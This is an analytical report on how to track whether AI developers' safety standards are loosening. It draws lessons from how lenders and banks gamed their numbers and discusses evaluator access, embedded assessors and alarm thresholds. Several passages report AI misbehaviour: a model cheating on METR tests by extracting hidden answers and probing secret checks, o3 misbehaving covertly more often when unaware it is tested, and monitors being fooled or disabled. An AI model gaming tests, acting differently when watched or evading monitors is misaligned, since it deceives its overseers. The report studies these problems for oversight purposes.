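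This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If coding models are also the easiest to test automatically, A, B and C might have cut their windows more than the other group anyway. One check is to repeat the calculation for placebo dates, on which no rival released anything important. The results should be close to zero. Suppose three earlier placebo dates give +1, −1 and −3 days. A 3-day gap can then appear without any important release, so the 4-day gap in March is weak evidence.

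Even a perfect pattern would prove little with so few firms. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if the release had no effect, the three largest cuts would still fall on A, B and C by chance one time in 20. With four developers, two of them exposed, the chance is one in six. Adding more releases by the same companies would help less than adding more companies, because one company's decisions tend to reflect the same executives and habits.

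Real data would be messier. METR's testing windows are the most consistent series, but they mostly come from OpenAI, so there is no good comparison group. Major releases also come so close together that it is hard to find a period before or after one that is unaffected by another. Developers often hear of a rival's plans and hurry in advance, which shortens the windows in the "before" column and makes the effect look smaller.

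An event that removed a competitor for unrelated reasons would be more informative. If OpenAI had been shortening its tests for fear of Anthropic, the twenty-day US suspension of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 could have given it room to lengthen them. But the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, and twenty days is a short time to change a release plan.

### Tightening in the middle of a race

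Developers held back several models in the autumn of 2026 while competition remained intense. If competition were the only influence on safety standards, we would expect developers to have kept loosening them.

New evidence about risk explains OpenAI's decisions better than competition does. In August, OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Part of the apparent tightening came from applying an existing rule to a more dangerous model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework already required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Following a rule that slows development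 is evidence that OpenAI's standards haven't fallen, but it doesn't mean that they rose.

Anthropic responded to some of the same evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that two things had convinced him to slow down. AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The new-evidence explanation predicts that competitors will tighten their safety standards after the same event, even those where it didn't happen. The six-week training delay announced in November fits this explanation slightly less well, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

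Competition may still have limited how far the companies went. A six-week delay is shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading US developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as hurting it competitively, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action and for government measures that change developers' incentives. Companies have a stake in such statements, since each would benefit from rules that slow its rivals. Developers may also find it hard to slow down together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation.

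Events in the autumn also give some support to the idea that companies copy each other's good practices. Anthropic committed to embedded assessors in September, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. But if other developers adopt them because of the accord, political pressure would explain the change at least as well as a race to the top.

The evidence is consistent with competition lowering safety standards and clear signs of danger sometimes outweighing competitive pressure. Anthropic's training delay, which the company may extend in January, could provide a further test. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic starts training with its new protections unfinished, competition would be the more likely explanation. If Anthropic instead waits for the protections and falls behind, concern about risk probably mattered more.

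## Which indicators can be gamed

When outsiders judge a company by a number, the company has a reason to improve that number whether or not it improves anything else. Some of the best evidence of how this happens comes from lending, because economists can check which loans defaulted among those whose records looked sound.

### How lenders and banks gamed their numbers

US lenders sold less than 30% of their subprime mortgages to investors in 1995 and more than 80% by 2006. Investors judged these loans mainly by recorded facts such as the borrower's FICO score, a credit score that usually falls between 500 and 800. A common rule of thumb advised against lending below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) compared loans on either side of that line. A borrower who scores 621 is hardly more reliable than one who scores 619, but lenders could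 sell the first borrower's loan much more easily, so they had less reason to check whether that borrower's job was secure.

The economists had data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little paperwork on the borrower's finances, investors bought more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans above the line should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was about 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 5%. For fully documented loans, the line was 600. Investors again bought twice as many loans above it, but default rates didn't differ significantly. This fits the explanation, since checking a borrower personally adds little when the paperwork already covers income and assets.

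Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute that the sale of loans was the cause. They had earlier found that defaults also jumped at 620 in a group of loans where the share sold to investors did not, so lenders may have used 620 as a screening rule of their own. Keys and colleagues replied that this group wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to government-sponsored mortgage companies. In both accounts, lenders screened applicants above 620 less carefully.

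A cut-off can discourage developers from testing a model further once it scores below the line. Suppose an AI developer must add expensive safeguards if a model completes more than half of a set of research tasks, and the model completes 48% (an invented figure). The developer then has little reason to find out whether giving the model better tools would have raised the score to 55%.

Statistical models of default failed for a related reason. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders were presumably using other information, such as what they learned in interviews. By 2006, the two figures explained almost 50%. Lenders had less reason to collect information that they couldn't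 pass on to investors. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) also found that the changes in subprime lenders' decisions involved features that the lenders did not report.

A default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults among later loans, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. Allowing for changes in house prices and repeatedly refitting the model to recent loans removed about half of the error. A model fitted to the earliest loans had an average error close to zero on loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales grew greatly.

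An indicator can stop working because people begin to rely on it. For example, researchers might find that models with short testing windows later prove to have more flaws. That correlation could disappear once a regulator starts ranking developers by the length of their testing windows.

Some sellers of mortgages passed on false figures. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors about individual mortgages with credit-bureau records. In 7–14% of loans, the sellers had misstated the borrower's equity in the house, for example by omitting a second mortgage. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. Every reputable seller had some misstated loans, and investors did not get a discount on the bonds that contained them.

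Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, looked for hidden second mortgages, inflated house valuations and false claims that the borrower would live in the house. About 48% of loans had at least one of these problems. In two thirds of the cases with a hidden second mortgage, the same lender had issued both loans, so it had a record of the second one.

*Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (Real Estate Research, Atlanta Fed, 2013) argues that sellers' misreporting of loan quality had little or no effect on what investors bought and probably didn't contribute significantly to the crisis. But anyone who used the sellers' figures to measure lending standards would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the sellers had good reputations. Economists could expose the false figures because someone else also had records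 of the same loans.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to outside tests of AI models, because the company being rated pays an outside agency for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied that question using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others.

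As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and Standard & Poor's ratings became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an investment-grade rating, compared with only 2.2 times in industries where it had a large share. Default doesn't seem to have been harder to predict in those industries, because accounting ratios predicted it no worse there than elsewhere.

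However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. The original result is therefore better treated as a warning than an established fact. A developer that can choose among several evaluators may prefer a lenient one, so a growing number of evaluators isn't by itself a sign of strict testing. The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire in December 2026 will be in much the same position as rating agencies.

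The most direct evidence comes from banks' own estimates of risk. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money) they needed to cover possible losses on each loan. Supervisors approved these models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimate of a company's chance of default determined the capital required for some loans but not others.

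*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. The estimates were 22–29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For example, if one bank put a company's chance of default at 1%, a bank whose capital requirement depended on the estimate might put it at 0.75%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital.

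This could happen without anyone falsifying an estimate. Risk estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, and banks underestimated risk more on loans they made after the reform. The models apparently got worse at measuring risk because banks no longer gained from measuring it well. Yet banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

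It is therefore useful to compare a number with something the same company does for another purpose. This works best when the company itself suffers from a mistake. German banks, for example, stood to lose money if they charged too little interest. US lenders passed the risk to investors by selling loans, and *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found that interest rates predicted default less well as lenders sold more of them. If an AI developer's system card rates the risk of sabotage as low, but its security team won't let the model near important code, the security team's decision is probably the better guide.

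### Applying the lessons to AI developers

Four questions follow from these cases:

- Who produces the number, and does a bad result cost them anything?
- How much does it cost to fake?
- Can the number improve while safety does not?
- Could a second source contradict it?

The table applies them to seven indicators. In every case the answer to the third question is yes, so the table shows how.

| Indicator | Who produces it | Cost of faking it | How it can improve while safety does not | Possible second source |
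|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule revisions | Anyone who compares the published texts | Low, but the evidence stays public | The text gets stricter and practice doesn't | Anyone with saved copies |
| Report lag | The developer sets the dates, and anyone can count the days | Very low | The system card is prompt but thin | Web archives |
| Share of planned tests finished | An external evaluator | Low if the evaluator cooperates | The plan omits the hard tests | A second evaluator of the same model |
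| Testing window | The developer or the evaluator | Low | Evaluators get more days with an unfinished model | The evaluator's own log |
| Holds | The developer | Very high for a finished product, almost nothing for an experiment | The company "holds" a model it never meant to release | An embedded assessor who can see launch plans |
| Safety share of computing power | The developer | Low | The company relabels other work | An auditor with access to chip logs |
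| Safety staff ratios | The developer | Almost nothing | The company relabels a team | Current and former staff |

The next table gives the most likely way to game each indicator and the sign that would reveal it. It ranks the indicators from hardest to easiest to game undetected, based on what outsiders could see in December 2026.

| Rank | Indicator | Likeliest way to game it | Sign that would reveal it |
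|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule revisions | Add many small promises to outweigh a large one that is gone | The total improves while the rules that can stop a release get weaker |
| 2 | Report lag | Publish a thin system card on release day and complete it later | Important test results first appear in amendments |
| 3 | Share of planned tests finished | Agree on an easy plan | The share rises while the plan gets shorter or loses its hardest tests |
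| 4 | Testing window | Hand over an early version sooner | Total days rise, but days with the final version do not |
| 5 | Holds | Announce a hold on a model that had no launch date | No launch plans or final tests from before the announcement |
| 6 | Safety share of computing power | Count product work as safety research | The share jumps, but the chips run the same jobs as before |
| 7 | Safety staff ratios | Move a product team under a safety manager | The number jumps without any hiring, and the team's work doesn't change |

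Rule revisions come first because the whole text is public and any outsider can repeat the count. A developer can pad its framework with minor promises, but everyone can see the padding. Report lag comes next for the same reason, although it is probably the easiest number to improve without doing any safety work, since a company only has to publish something on time.

The share of planned tests finished ranks above the length of the testing window because finishing more tests takes work, while a developer can lengthen the window just by sending an unfinished model earlier. This ranking assumes that the evaluator sets the plan independently. If the developer can talk the evaluator out of difficult tests, the share should rank below the window.

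Holds are the hardest indicator to classify. A company that cancels a finished product gives up months of sales, so a genuine hold costs more than any other signal in the table. But outsiders often can't tell a finished product from an experiment the company would have dropped anyway.

The share of computing power spent on safety and the ratio of safety staff to other staff are the easiest indicators to game, because only the developer has the records. Staff ratios are the easier of the two, since computing jobs leave logs of which chips they ran on, while a developer can give employees safety titles whatever work they do.

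Better access could change this ranking. For example, computing share could rank above the testing window if an independent auditor regularly checked the chip logs. The ranking is based only on how hard each indicator is to game. The text of a framework is hard to fake, but it is less direct evidence of what happens before a release than the tests are.

No regulator yet penalises a developer for a short window or a small safety team, so developers have had limited reason to game these numbers. The German banks' estimates became inaccurate once something depended on them. An AI indicator's good record from before it has consequences may therefore be weak evidence that it will be reliable afterwards.

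### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

External evaluators are the second source for several of these indicators, but they usually need the developer's permission to test its models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests result from this. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may get less time with the next model, or none.

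Confidentiality agreements can also let a developer block an evaluator's conclusions. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

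Evaluators also have to trust much of what developers tell them. Charnock and colleagues note that the information evaluators receive about a model is limited and often impossible to verify. If a developer says it tested the model with the best available tools, an evaluator who can only send questions to the model cannot check the claim.

Still, evaluators that depend on developers sometimes criticize them. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR had used private material from Anthropic for the review, and it later received more access to the company. This is evidence that evaluators don't only approve what they are shown, though one case can't establish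 that they are safe from retaliation.

Developers can also game tests by training a model on the questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Secret tests are harder to game but expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

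### When the model games the test

Some models cheat on tests without help from their developers. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check.

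METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored Sol's cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time.

| How METR scores runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

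The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of what Sol can do. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting the run as a success may overstate its ability. Leaving out these runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

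METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because the outside test had failed, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 guessed that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A developer's reported rate of misbehaviour could therefore fall over several models only because each was better at spotting tests.

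Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of the cases where it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases where it didn't say so. The model mentioned a suspicion in only 0.8% of cases. Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own testers, including to a model's internal activity and to any tool that makes the model less aware of being tested. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access, but the experiment on o3 did require the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

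Deeper access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak secrets or, if they work for several developers, unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think technical controls and safeguards from other industries can probably manage these risks.

Cheating also makes it hard to interpret a low number of incidents. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol misbehaving and shared the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model had a much cleaner record, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is another reason for developers to report how much planted misbehaviour their monitors catch.

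### A reason for a change is not a list of changes

Disclosure laws could make some of these indicators less dependent on developers' goodwill. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, would give them 72 hours and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

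Developers can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. The code expects independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, only to disclose the extent to which they did.

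The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it, so a developer could formally comply while giving them very little. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. A minor update might need only questions and answers, a large jump in ability would need some access to the model's internals, and a step change would need full access. If regulators adopted definitions like these, outsiders could at least check whether a developer had met them.

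Zhu reports that under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and add a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

A justification is easy to satisfy without revealing much. In an invented example, a developer doubles the time between its safety tests from three months to six and drops a promise to let outsiders repeat them. It explains that it has "streamlined its evaluations in light of experience". This may be an accurate reason for both changes, but a reader wouldn't learn of either. A list would have two lines:

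- Interval between tests: three months before, six months now (weaker)
- Outside repetition of tests: promised before, no longer promised (weaker)

Anyone could check these lines against the old and new texts, and could then argue with the reason.

Zhu found no sign that the duty to justify changes had helped. Developers' accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in three revisions from before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five later revisions. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, and several came from companies or periods with little in common. A company can also write a long, sincere justification that misses important changes. In its account of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger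 safeguards.

A marked-up copy of the text is a better indicator than a written summary. When Anthropic revised version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the company's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Even a marked-up copy can hide a material change among hundreds of punctuation fixes, and it doesn't show whether a rule has become stricter. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and state whether it makes the rules stricter or weaker.

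Developers may leave changes out of a changelog without meaning to mislead. The people who write it tend to describe the changes they had in mind and may overlook the rest. Oversight would explain why some changes go unmentioned, but not why developers describe changes that weaken their rules less clearly than improvements. Zhu thinks a better explanation for this pattern is that organisations show outsiders their best side. Requiring developers to list every change would address both causes. It would also help auditors who check a company against its current rules and might otherwise never learn that last year's were stricter.

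The two state laws mainly cover documents and incidents. They may make rule revisions and report lag better indicators, though these are already the hardest to fake. They don't require developers to publish their staff ratios or the share of computing power they use for safety.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessors could help with the indicators that depend on private records. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies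 they assess.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. These four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could keep a warning from appearing until after the release.

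METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't reproduce its reasoning.

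The access still let METR point out a problem it could not have identified from the public version alone. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same report was less certain. It put the most likely figure just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it made an uncertain estimate sound settled.

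Embedded work can also test safeguards that outsiders never see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared private information and their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they would an AI agent's reasoning. METR intends to repeat such company-wide assessments periodically instead of tying them to releases, which would make it harder for a developer to appear careful only before a launch.

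The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to check the company, since Anthropic can withdraw whatever power it has granted. A bank can't dismiss its government examiner. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties that close might have to refuse an audit.

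These objections are right that METR has no authority to order Anthropic to delay a model or hire more safety staff. But an assessor can contradict a false number without that authority, and METR has already publicly criticised Anthropic's claims twice. The greater weakness is that the arrangement lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. A law that guaranteed access, or a contract Anthropic couldn't end early, would make it more like bank supervision.

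METR has the right to disclose when Anthropic redacts a report and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could track these tables over time. If METR could discuss 12 of 20 important pieces of evidence in one report and only 5 of 20 in the next (invented figures), readers would know they had less evidence to check, even if METR's conclusion was just as reassuring.

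## Combining the indicators and deciding when to raise an alarm

Testing windows, release rules, holds and safety resources usually give mixed signals, with some pointing to stricter safety standards and others to looser ones. Anyone tracking them has to decide how to combine them and how much loosening justifies an alarm. Economists have studied the same problem in banking for decades, yet a crisis follows only about half of their indicators' warnings. In December 2026, the AI indicators show looser written rules and some stricter practices, but several of the most useful figures are missing.

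### One grade for each company

The Future of Life Institute already combines indicators in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades. The table compares the results with those of the December 2025 edition.

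| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
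| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | None |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's letter grade dropped because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its letter grade stayed the same.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's safety framework grade still rose from C+ to B− because the reviewers also credited its detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. A company can evidently raise its grade by writing a more thorough document, even if it drops the rule most likely to stop a model.

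The overall score can also hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, the domain closest to pre-release testing. Anthropic's overall score barely changed because its grades rose in four other domains.

Grades also come late. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24. A reader who compared the old and new policies could have found the change that day, but someone who relied on the index would have learned of it more than four months later.

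Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views probably affect the grades. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and on another if they answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator measures how carefully a company tests its models. But anyone can check the finding about pause commitments against the companies' published texts, and it is correct for Anthropic.

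Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Businesses that download Mistral's models can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to indicators designed for models that a company runs itself, such as whether it publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model). But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework. Testing before release is also more important for open models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

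Comparisons between editions are less reliable than they look. In July, the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Two of the eight earlier reviewers had left and a new one had joined. Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator. Any of these factors could move a score by 0.03. The index is therefore better for comparing companies' general practice than for detecting a standard that started to fall last month.

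### Asking evaluators every quarter

The people who test models may notice a falling standard before it shows up in any document. A quarterly survey of external evaluators and safety staff could collect what they know, as the Federal Reserve does with loan officers. It could also be quick, since the Federal Reserve gave banks from June 17 to July 2 to answer its July 2026 survey and had published the results by August 3.

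The Federal Reserve's survey wording suits this problem well. The Federal Reserve tells banks to report changes in how they enforce existing policies as changes in policy, so the answers cover what banks do as well as what they have written down. It also asks for reasons. In the January 2026 survey, all 16 banks that answered a question about why they had eased standards or terms for business loans called more aggressive competition a somewhat or very important reason. The survey covers changes in standards each quarter and their level once a year.

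An AI version could ask each respondent about one developer:

1. Over the past three months, how has the evidence this developer requires before releasing a model of a given ability and risk changed? (Tightened considerably, tightened somewhat, basically unchanged, eased somewhat, eased considerably.) Please report a change in how strictly it enforces a rule as a change in the rule.
2. If there was a change, how important were better testing methods, new evidence about risk, a rival's release, a government demand and cost? (Not important, somewhat important, very important.)
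3. In the past three months, did you hold back a safety concern because of how the developer might react?
4. Once a year: where is the standard now, compared with the strictest and loosest you have seen at this developer since 2024?

The phrase "of a given ability and risk" matters because the same tests can be too weak for a more dangerous model.

Suppose 40 people reply, of whom 4 report tightening, 26 no change and 10 easing. The net percentage is (4 − 10) ÷ 40 = −15%. The Federal Reserve uses "moderate" for figures above 10% and up to 20%, so by its labels this would count as a moderate net easing. But if eight of the ten reports of easing concern the same developer, that company has loosened its standard while most of the industry hasn't. The survey's organisers should therefore publish how many developers the reports of easing cover.

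Anonymity is hard to protect in such a small field. If only two organisations tested a model, its developer could easily guess which one complained. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also have made staff elsewhere more cautious. A university or another body independent of developers and regulators should collect the answers. It could publish only totals that combine answers from at least ten people and cover at least three developers.

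Random answers could further protect respondents on the most sensitive questions. Before answering yes or no, each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip determine the answer. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is true. The coins alone produce "yes" from 25% of respondents on average, so if 40% say yes, the estimated true share is (40 − 25) ÷ 0.5 = 30%. With 40 respondents, however, the coins add a typical error of about 14 percentage points, so this method would detect only large changes.

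Some answers will still be slanted, because safety staff who want a larger budget have reason to report that standards are easing, and evaluators who want access to the next model have reason to avoid reporting it. The survey would also have no track record at first, and even the loan officer survey has proved useful mainly for predicting slowdowns, not loan losses.

### When careful developers lose customers

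The average standard in an industry can fall even if no developer changes its own. In the AI Safety Index, for example, the average score fell from 1.56 for the eight companies in the December edition to 1.27 for the nine in July. Without Mistral, the July average would have been 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for about two fifths of the fall.

The same thing happens when customers move to a less careful developer. To measure it, give each developer a score for its standard and weight the score by the developer's share of AI use. The change in the weighted average then splits exactly into two sums over all developers:

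- Effect of changed standards = Σ (average share × change in standard)
- Effect of changed market shares = Σ (average standard × change in share)

"Average" here means the average of the developer's figures at the start and end of the period. In this invented example, standards run from 0 to 100.

| | Standard, year 1 | Standard, year 2 | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 80 | 76 | 70% | 50% |
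| Lax developer | 40 | 40 | 30% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | **68** | **58** | | |

The average fell by 10 points. The careful developer lowered its standard by 4 points and had an average market share of 60%, so the change in standards accounts for 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4 points. The change in market shares accounts for 78 × (−0.2) + 40 × 0.2 = −7.6 points. About three quarters of the fall came from customers switching to the lax developer.

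An agreement among careful developers to stop cutting corners would barely reduce those 7.6 points, and might increase them if customers left for a developer outside it. A legal minimum that covers every developer would address them directly. Similarly, the growth of subprime lending before the financial crisis would have lowered the average mortgage standard even if every lender had left its own rules unchanged.

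Weighting developers' safety standards by market share works poorly for some dangers, because a model that escapes human control inside a company could do enormous harm even if it has no customers. Anyone who publishes the weighted average should also publish the lowest standard among the developers with the most capable models.

### How often an alarm should be right

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing real trouble. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann tested this trade-off in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, using data from 42 countries and territories. One of their main indicators is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt, as a share of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend.

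In the United Kingdom, a threshold of 9 percentage points would have raised alarms before the crises of 1991 and 2007, along with some false ones. A threshold above 11.5 would have reduced the false alarms but missed the 2007 crisis, while one below 9 would have added false alarms without catching any more crises.

Nobody knows exactly how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore considered only thresholds that caught at least two thirds of past crises within a three-year horizon, and chose the one with the fewest false alarms per crisis caught. This threshold marks their red zone, and a lower one that catches at least 90% of crises marks their amber zone. Across all the countries, a credit gap of 9 points came before 80% of 30 crises and gave a false alarm in about 21% of normal periods.

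An indicator that catches 80% of crises is right less than 80% of the time when it raises an alarm, because normal periods are much more common than crises and produce many false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose safety standards erode in 20% of quarters, and an indicator detects erosion 70% of the time but gives a false alarm in 20% of the other quarters. Out of 100 quarters, the indicator would raise an alarm in 14 of the 20 with erosion and in 16 of the 80 without it. Only 14 of its 30 alarms, or 47%, would be correct.

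Requiring two indicators to agree makes an alarm more reliable. If their errors are independent, both detect erosion in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the cases where it occurs, and both give a false alarm in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cases where it doesn't. About 75% of alarms are then correct (9.8 of every 13), but the rule misses 51% of erosion cases.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Erosion caught | False alarms in other quarters | Alarms that are right |
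|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 91% | 36% | 39% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 49% | 4% | 75% |
| Both of two correlated indicators | 56% | 10% | 58% |

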